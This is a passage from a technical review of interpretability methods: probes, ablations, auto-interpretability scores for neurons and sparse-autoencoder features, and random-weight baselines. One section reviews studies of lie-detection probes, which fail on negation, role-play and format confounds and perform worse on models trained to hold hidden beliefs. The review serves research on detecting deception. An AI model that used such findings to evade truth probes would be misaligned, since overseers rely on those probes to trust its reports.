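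Even the LEACE comparison may overstate how much the model uses the property. Removing 41 random directions out of 768 removes about 5% of the variation in the activations on average, while directions that separate grammatical classes could well contain more. A better control would remove random directions that contain the same amount of variation. *Refit the Probe* used this control in its small networks and lost at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance, so in those networks, at least, the damage came from removing the particular direction.

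### Backups and second copies

The opposite error is to conclude that a model doesn't use a property because an ablation didn't hurt the model's performance. *Refit the Probe* examines the common shortcut of removing only the direction that a probe found. One of its networks tracked whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, and a probe could read this with an accuracy of 0.987. After the researcher removed that probe's direction, a newly trained probe had an accuracy of 0.988. The information was still present in other directions, so the ablation had not tested whether the network needed it.

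A large drop in accuracy is just as ambiguous. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced a network's accuracy by about a third, although a new probe could still read the bracket depth perfectly. The later layers may have relied on one copy of the information while another copy remained.

The paper then used INLP to remove many directions from networks trained on the odd-or-even task and on another task that tracks a series of rearrangements. Removing a single direction had reduced these networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. When up to 100 of the 128 directions were removed, the networks lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, but they lost at most 3.9% when equally many random directions were removed. So the networks depended on the information the probes had read, and removing one direction had little effect because it removed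 only part of that information.

One network was an exception. After the removal of 23 directions, a new linear probe performed close to chance, yet the network solved the task as well as before. It may have stored the answer in a form that no linear probe can read. An ablation that doesn't hurt performance can't rule this out, even when a new probe shows that all the linear information is gone.

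Models can also compensate for an ablation while they run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which ablating one attention layer makes a later attention layer contribute more, partly making up for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites a similar effect in GPT-2's circuit for the indirect object task, where a backup attention head takes over when researchers ablate the heads that normally supply the name. A component can therefore normally play a substantial role but show little effect when ablated alone. Ablating the backups as well can reveal that role, but only if the researcher knows where they are.

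### Truth probes outside their training data

Researchers also train probes to detect whether a statement is true or whether a model is lying. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) found that the SAE features most aligned with such a probe need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. This might not matter for a lie detector, which can be useful even if the model doesn't use the features it reads. But the probe must track truth itself, not something that was merely correlated with truth in its training data.

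In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones can fail when the statements are negated. They trained probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B using statements about subjects such as cities, animals and companies. On scientific facts, a subject left out of training, the probe on the best layer was 82.6% accurate. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the same probes scored 40.8%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 52.6%.

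A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 17% on the negations, because it would have been wrong on the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. The probes therefore responded to negation somewhat, but they did not consistently reverse their answers, as tracking truth would require.

Negated statements are easy to add to the training data, and later researchers added them. Levinstein and Herrmann also object more generally that researchers can only train on statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and that these also tend to be widely believed, easy to verify and common in textbooks. A probe for any of these properties would do well on the same data. Accuracy also doesn't show that the model believes the statements the probe labels as true. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle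 who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them.

The problem persists in much larger models. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked models factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept the questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered falsely. They first tested the probes with each answer placed after the prompt that had produced it. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label.

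A third test compared true answers that broke the prompt's instructions with false answers that followed them. For example, the prompt required an answer in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)" with "[11]" as answers to 7 + 6. These are AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that true answers always rank above false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | True answer breaks the format rule |
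|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes were trained on data in which the instructions predicted whether the answer was honest, which probably explains much of their decline. It doesn't explain all of it, since another probe trained on similar instructions fell only from 0.921 to 0.824. The probe with an AUC of 0.328 ranked the false answer higher about two thirds of the time, which is too often to be noise. Its score tracked something negatively correlated with truth in the second test, such as how likely the answer was or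 whether it suited the role.

The fourth probe barely changed between the first two tests but failed the third almost completely, so a probe that handles one change of data can still fail on another. The new probe's perfect score on the third test is unsurprising, because its training data included orders to answer wrongly. Its 0.976 on the characters is stronger evidence, because its training data included no role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confounders remain. On the newer model Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the bracket test and two similar ones but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

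They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Someone who thinks a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying could consider a probe correct if it follows the character's beliefs. This would change the conclusion about the role-play test but not the one about the bracket test, where the probes preferred a wrong sum because its format was right.

The activations may still contain a general signal of truth despite these failures. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also studied Llama 3.3 70B, and each of its probes had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. One probe's AUC fell to about 0.28 on other kinds of statements, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them. It is harder to test whether such a probe would work on a kind of lie missing from its training data.

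*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) came closer to that case with 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Across 31 ordinary models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, detectors of prompted lies worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A language model that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had also used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs.

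## Written descriptions of neurons scored on selected examples

A probe tests for a property the researcher has already chosen. A researcher studying a neuron or an SAE feature usually has no property in mind and must first find out what activates it. Language models usually write the descriptions of neurons and features, as with feature 28,098, and also score those descriptions.

### How a description gets its score

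Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It has four steps:

1. Run the model over a large collection of text and find the excerpts on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show these excerpts and the activations to GPT-4 and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
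3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some test excerpts, and have it predict how active the neuron is at each token.
4. Correlate the predictions with the true activations.

The correlation is called the auto-interpretability score, and computing it this way is called simulation. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly. It also warned that even high-scoring descriptions could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because they only describe a correlation.

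Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer must predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed scores that take less because they need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads whole sentences and decides which ones activate the feature. For a feature that responds to positions in American football, especially the tight end, it should pick a sentence about a tight end and reject one about the names of months. In fuzzing, the scorer reads sentences with some words marked and decides whether those words activate the feature. A description that names the right words but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

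### Where selection enters

A researcher who presents only the neurons with the best scores makes the same circular selection that Vul and colleagues found in brain-imaging studies. Each score is based on a few excerpts, so some will be high by chance.

The choice of excerpts in step 2 also affects the description. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the most activating excerpts produces concise, specific descriptions that miss much of what activates the feature. Randomly chosen activating excerpts produce broader descriptions, which sometimes cover the strongest cases less well, and sampling evenly from weak to strong activations can make the description too vague to be useful. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", which could be described too broadly as "the word *stop*" or too narrowly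 as "*stop* after *don't*".

The score penalises a description for being too broad only if the test excerpts include text that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that Bills and colleagues scored each description on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance that any of the five contains it is about 0.5%, so the description would almost always get a perfect score despite being wrong about 2001.

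Scores on random negatives also don't reflect how rare most features are. Suppose a scorer using a description recognises 90% of the texts that activate a feature and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of both, it is right 94.5% of the time. But according to Paulo and colleagues, a feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, or fewer than 100 in a million. In a million contexts, the scorer would correctly flag about 90 at most and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of the texts it flagged would activate the feature.

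### One neuron with several apparent meanings

A neuron's description can also depend on which text collection the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear description and consistent examples to support it.

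To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Furthest along a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Chosen at random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

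The gap between 80% and 14% is far too large to be chance, so the patterns are real. But random directions in the activations gave patterns just as often as neurons did, so a pattern in the top sentences is no evidence that the neuron has a special role in the network. The neurons also averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four text collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the space of activations, and within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours with a common topic, and the topic changes with the collection. Some patterns may also come from the annotators, who found anywhere from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

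The top sentences from different collections aren't always comparable, though. In 62% of comparisons between two collections, the ranges of the top ten activations didn't overlap, so one collection's top sentences all activated the neuron less than any of the other's. If a neuron had one true meaning and a researcher took the top ten sentences from a collection in which that meaning never occurs, the neuron would also appear to have a second meaning.

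Some directions keep their meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. In a single collection, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs passed this check, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four collections, but chance would produce almost none. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion should be weaker for neurons that promote a particular next token, and for text from many sources. Its top excerpts for each neuron came from at least two sources. It acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

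### Testing the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested the highest-scoring descriptions, sampling 300 of the about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons with a score of at least 0.8. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. To look for false negatives, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

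Precision, the share of words matching a description that activated the neuron, was 0.64. For example, "Thursday" did not activate a neuron described as responding to days of the week. Recall, the share of activating passages that the description covered, was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons, so the descriptions do carry information about their neurons.

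The test is stricter than the claim Bills and colleagues made. It counts any activation above zero, while they said only that a high-scoring description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between the F1 score and the original score. This is weak evidence of how useful the original score is in general, since all 300 descriptions had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in so narrow a range.

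In their second test, Huang and colleagues measured the neurons' causal effects. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from a prompt about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, on neurons chosen by their descriptions, by correlation, or at random. Neurons with high-scoring descriptions of the concept had about as much effect as random ones, except for a modest advantage on numbers. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words in the test prompts had far more effect. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. Some groups of neurons therefore did have a causal role in representing the concepts, but the written descriptions were a poor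 way to find them.

Ambiguous wording in the descriptions is part of the problem. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which leaves even more room for interpretation.

### The same feature scored twice

A score is a poor guide to a feature if it changes whenever someone repeats the scoring. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores change, using SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment. In each of four experiments, they changed one part of the procedure: the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, or the wording of the description. In a fifth, they compared three SAE architectures.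 Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used purity, which measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that express the described concept.

Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and about 0 if the scores reveal nothing stable about the features. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

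| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples (5 draws) | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Text collection (4 collections) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Model writing the description (2 models) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description (4 versions) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on wording, but none of the four scores is stable when the examples change. For each draw, van der Ben and colleagues picked ten excerpts at random from the feature's 100 most activating ones. Three of the five draws for feature 2208 led to the same printed description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Since the description was the same, the difference must come from the excerpts used for scoring. The detection score was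 0.65 every time.

Low stability across text collections is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in program code and in an encyclopedia. The description of feature 7223 was about bacteria when it was based on general web text, and about computer viruses when it was based on code. Both could be parts of one broader concept. The same may be true of some of the patterns in BERT.

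Van der Ben and colleagues then divided the variance in scores among the five sources. For all four metrics and both models, the four parts of the procedure together accounted for more of the variance than the SAE architecture did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw was the largest source. The paper's text puts its share at 59% and architecture's at less than 7%, while the table of confidence intervals gives 50% (46–54%) and 2%. Architecture's largest share in the table is 15%, for detection on Apertus.

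The draw also changes which features look best, so a researcher who studies the top ten in a dictionary could easily have ended up with a different ten. Two random lists of ten from 239 features would share 0.4 features on average. On Pythia-160M, the top-ten lists by simulation score from two draws overlapped no more than that. The overlap was about twice the chance level for detection and six times for fuzzing. Ties may explain some of the low overlap for detection, because its scores in the paper's examples take only four values, from 0.50 to 0.65.

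According to van der Ben and colleagues, averages remain steady and so conceal this instability. That is true of detection and fuzzing but not of simulation, as the averages for the five draws show:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia-160M | Simulation, Apertus-8B | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
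| Third | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Fourth | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Fifth | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Independent random draws are unlikely to produce the simulation columns. With 239 features and a standard deviation of about 0.3, the average should vary by only about 0.02 from draw to draw, but it ranges over 0.65, and almost identically for two unrelated models. Something must have differed between the draws for all features at once. A shared random seed may have picked the same positions in every feature's list of 100 excerpts. If so, the 59% partly reflects a systematic shift rather than noise in individual features. A uniform shift would not affect the overlap between top-ten lists, which depends only on rankings.

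This matters for comparisons between SAE architectures, a common use of these scores. Noise in individual feature scores averages out over a few hundred features. The largest difference between architectures on Pythia-160M was a Cohen's d of 0.44, for simulation. With 250 features per SAE, that gives z = 0.44 × √(250/2) ≈ 4.9, which is highly significant even though architecture explains little of the variance. A shift that affects all features doesn't average out, but it largely cancels if a researcher scores both SAEs on the same draws. A researcher comparing scores from two papers with different procedures can't rely on that cancellation. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws and reporting the intraclass correlation or the overlap between top lists.

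They say they studied reliability, which is whether a score stays the same on repetition, and not validity, which is whether it measures how well people can understand a feature. A scorer that simply gave longer descriptions higher scores could be perfectly reliable without being valid. But a score that changes completely with each draw can't be a valid measure of a single feature. They used only one scorer model and one layer of each network, so the exact percentages may not hold for other set-ups.

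### Scores and steering

Researchers can use SAE features to steer a language model's text towards a concept, by adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with higher auto-interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity (how many features are active at once). A language model rated the steered text on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

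The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). In a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score therefore steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs but not clearly positive among those with the most active features.

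Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token when amplified, and kept only the subset that steered best in each SAE. The correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero. They take this as further evidence that the two diverge, but the selection alone could produce some of the drop. Keeping only the best features makes the SAEs more alike in how well they steer, which weakens any correlation. In their workflow, they also compare interpretability with the gain from this selection, and an SAE that already steered well has less to gain.

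The link between descriptions and steering may also be weak because the descriptions come from the inputs that activate a feature, while steering depends on the feature's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. They therefore also proposed a score based on the text a model writes while a researcher intervenes on the feature.

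### Inputs that should activate a feature but don't

Examples of text that activates a feature can't show which similar texts don't activate it. The description "harmful requests" might score well even if the feature responds to only a tenth of harmful requests, because the randomly chosen texts used as negative examples seldom include the other nine tenths.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this without using a description. They gave 15 excerpts that activated a feature to GPT-4.1-mini and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They sampled 10,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, which has about a million features, and kept the 2,061 that had enough examples and still activated on shortened excerpts.

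Most of these features had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Across all the features, the correlation between sensitivity and auto-interpretability score was 0.24. Where a feature had high sensitivity but a low score, Tian and colleagues mainly attribute this to noise in the score, because those features looked interpretable when they read the examples.

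Low sensitivity could mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a high-scoring feature, mixed with real activating excerpts and texts written for other features. People rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the real excerpts. So the imitations were good, and the features did miss texts that seemed to belong. One known cause is that training an SAE to use few features at once can leave a general feature, such as one for mathematics, inactive whenever a more specific one, such as algebra, is active.

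The 6% figure applies only to features that passed the filter, which removed 79% of the sample and may have favoured simpler features. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries for seven kinds of SAE.

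## Sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines

A feature with a high auto-interpretability score may reflect only patterns in the text, or an accident of how the SAE divides up the activations, rather than anything the language model learned. Researchers have checked for this with two kinds of random baseline. Some train an ordinary SAE on a language model with random weights, while others keep the trained model and fix part of the SAE at random values.

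### SAEs for language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised copies of each model:

- a copy with the weights from before training began
- a copy with new random weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
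- a copy with the same kind of random weights, but with the trained embeddings

They also ran a noise control that kept the model's trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. The token "dog", for example, had a different vector each time, so the activations held no consistent information about the text.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained model and the random copies overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as model size increased. They got similar results when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text.

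The averages could differ even though the scores overlap. The paper prints scores for 16 of the trained model's features, and their standard deviation is 0.11. With 100 features per SAE, that gives the difference between two averages a margin of error of about 0.03, so an advantage of that size could go undetected in any one comparison. But the random copies score so far above the noise control that a high average score on its own is very weak evidence of training.

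### How many tokens a feature responds to

Heap and colleagues expected random models to produce simpler features, so they also measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. For each distinct token t, they added up the feature's activation on t across its top examples and divided by the total to get a share pₜ. The token entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

which is zero if the feature activates on a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more of them. These are the randomly chosen features that the paper prints for layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B:

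| Model | Description, shortened | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Numbers used as identifiers | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained | Nouns related to death and mourning | 0.544 | 0.867 |
| Random, trained embeddings | The token "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Random, trained embeddings | Various nouns of different types | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Noise control | Function words or punctuation | 0.583 | 0.472 |
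| Noise control | Nouns or common function words | 0.549 | 0.485 |

The feature for "record" has the highest score and needs no learned computation beyond telling one token from another. The other random feature isn't much more complicated, since all five of its printed examples contain "blind". It scored only 0.665, probably because its description was vague.

A wrong description can also score well. One feature of the random network at layer 12 scored 0.926 with a description about the letters "ol", although its five printed examples contain "undaunted", "vaunted", "headhunted" or "haunted". The scorer may have relied on the repeated marking of the same fragment, which would require no description. Scoring each feature with another feature's description would show how often wrong descriptions score well.

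Token entropy distinguishes trained models from random ones much better than the scores do. It rises from layer to layer in the trained models but tends to stay low in the random ones. In random models, features that respond to more tokens get lower scores. Some features of the trained model have both high entropy and a high score, and these are the best candidates for something the model learned.

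Entropy is useful only together with the score, because the noise control also has high entropy. It can also miss learned features. A feature that activates on "record" only when the text is about athletics would have zero entropy, even though the model must use context to distinguish this use of the word from others. Heap and colleagues accept that entropy does not measure abstraction directly.

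### Random networks preserve real structure

One reply to these results is that there is nothing wrong with the descriptions. The random network really does have a feature for "record", and the description of it is correct. Heap and colleagues make this argument themselves. Suppose that the activations entering a layer are x = Dz + noise, where z is a list of concepts, nearly all of them absent at any one time, and D holds a direction for each. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

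Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The concepts z are unchanged and only their directions are new, so an SAE may still be able to find them.

Random networks may also add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, an SAE could encode the output with fewer active features than the input. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models. In the noise control, where tokens had no consistent vectors, even a trained network gave scores near chance, which suggests that the interpretable part of the structure comes from the text.

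The reply is therefore a defence of the descriptions but not of the inference that training produced the features. It also suggests that random models should do worse where single tokens carry less information about the concepts of interest. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way particular words are.

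They also cite earlier work on one-layer language models, where auto-interpretability scores did distinguish trained models from random ones. This fits the wider gap they found for small models, but nobody has explained why the gap narrows in larger models. One possible explanation is dictionary size. Their SAEs had 64 features per entry in the activations, or about 33,000 for Pythia-70M and 262,000 for Pythia-6.9B. The models' vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary has room for a feature for every token. But on Pythia-160M, the trained and random models ranked in the same order with dictionaries of about 12,000 to 98,000 features, which counts against this explanation.

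Other tests distinguish trained models from random ones more clearly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used set of tests for SAEs and applied several of them to SAEs for Pythia-1B before and after the model was trained.

| Test | What it measures | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability, by detection | Whether descriptions predict activations | Trained, slightly |
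| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features reveal a concept | Trained, clearly |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating a few features removes a bias, such as using gender to predict profession | Trained, clearly |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating features for one class harms only the probe for that class | Random |

Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the last row, because they designed the tests to compare SAEs for the same model. Ordinary probes on all the activations were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one, so the probes that the test perturbs start from different accuracies. Some of the trained model's advantage in sparse probing also comes from this difference in what the activations contain, rather than from how the SAE divides them up.

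*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives another reason to distrust two of these tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Chanin scored SAEs at many points during their training. With 500 ablated features, the scores on both tests got worse as training went on. That leaves sparse probing as the best evidence in the table that the trained model's features are different.

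### Random parts in the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the dictionary. An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activations x:

zⱼ = f(eⱼ · x + bⱼ), x̂ = Σ zⱼ dⱼ + c

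Here eⱼ holds the encoder weights for feature j and dⱼ is its direction. The function f sets most of the zⱼ to zero. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

1. In the frozen decoder, each direction dⱼ keeps its random starting value and only the encoder learns.
2. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.
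3. In the frozen encoder, the weights eⱼ keep their random starting values, while the thresholds and the directions learn.

They report that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). In causal editing, a researcher copies some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", aiming to change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and preserving the others.

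Each of these figures is for the baseline that did best on that test. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test, as the results for the BatchTopK architecture show. These SAEs, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, have 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active at a time.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
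| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The baselines also look weaker when compared with the scores possible without an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues report that probing single entries of the raw activations gives 0.65 on the same layer. The trained SAE beats that by 0.07, the frozen decoder by 0.04 and the soft-frozen decoder by 0.01, while the frozen encoder scores below it. For causal editing, an intervention that changed nothing would fail completely on the intended fact and succeed completely on the others, for a score of about 0.5. The frozen decoder barely exceeds this. At layer 19, all the SAEs score between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test provides almost no information about any of them.

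Interpretability and probing scores depend on which texts activate a feature, and the encoder determines that. Two of the three baselines have an encoder that was trained freely, so their scores aren't the scores of random features. The baseline with the frozen encoder is the fairest, and only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7. Its average therefore can't exceed 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. It is still surprising that so many random features have a good description. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that the sentences furthest along a random direction in BERT often shared a pattern.

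### Gaps smaller than the noise

Whether 0.69 matches 0.72 depends on how much the scores vary by chance. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, then used the spread to calculate the smallest reliable difference between two single runs: 0.035 for probing with one feature, 0.012 for probing with five, and 0.016 for auto-interpretability.

By this standard, the gap of 0.03 in one-feature probing could be noise, but the gap of 0.05 with five features could not. The gap of 0.03 in interpretability exceeds the threshold of 0.016, but that threshold is for the standard settings, which score 1,000 features. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 in a single run. If most of the noise comes from the choice of features, the threshold for 200 features is 0.016 × √5 ≈ 0.036, and this gap could be noise too.

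Korznikov and colleagues also repeated the other tests with three seeds, on three layers from two language models. The trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-feature probing and causal editing. These included 39 of the 48 comparisons with SAEs that had a fully frozen encoder or decoder, but only 2 of the 12 with the soft-frozen decoder. Significance tests have little power with three seeds, so the remaining comparisons don't establish that the trained SAEs and the baselines are equally good.

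Much of the paper's case thus rests on the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. If r is its random start, the SAE can learn

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 directions coming within the permitted range of a given true feature is below one in 10³¹⁵. But if u points along a true feature, d has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen direction can carry a great deal of learned information.

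They also tried stricter limits. Causal editing scored 0.712 when the similarity had to stay above 0.9, and 0.681 when it had to stay above 0.95. It scored 0.562 with directions frozen at the same kind of random start. So letting the directions turn by up to 18 degrees, the most the 0.95 limit allows, is enough for most of the improvement over frozen directions. This supports their view that an SAE can score well while staying near its random start, but it doesn't show that random directions do as well as learned ones.

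### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each example from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 features and the correct sparsity.

When all the true features were equally common, three of the four architectures explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, learned a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active in every example, recovered 99.9% of the true features. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of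 the features and the others only 7–9%.

The SAEs mainly recovered the most common features. With the frequencies used in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features and still capture a good part of the activity in the data. Missing features matters less to someone who wants a summary of the activations than to someone looking for a rare feature, such as one for deception.

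Explained variance may still help to rank SAEs, even though a high value doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a public synthetic dataset in which features are correlated. With 20 active features, ranking the architectures by explained variance gave the same order as ranking them by how closely their directions matched the true ones, with TopK first in both.

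On Gemma, the frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive as those of the other architectures. This doesn't show that TopK's success was an artifact of the synthetic data, as Korznikov and colleagues conclude, because by their own argument the tests they used can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features.

### What a high score would mean for one feature

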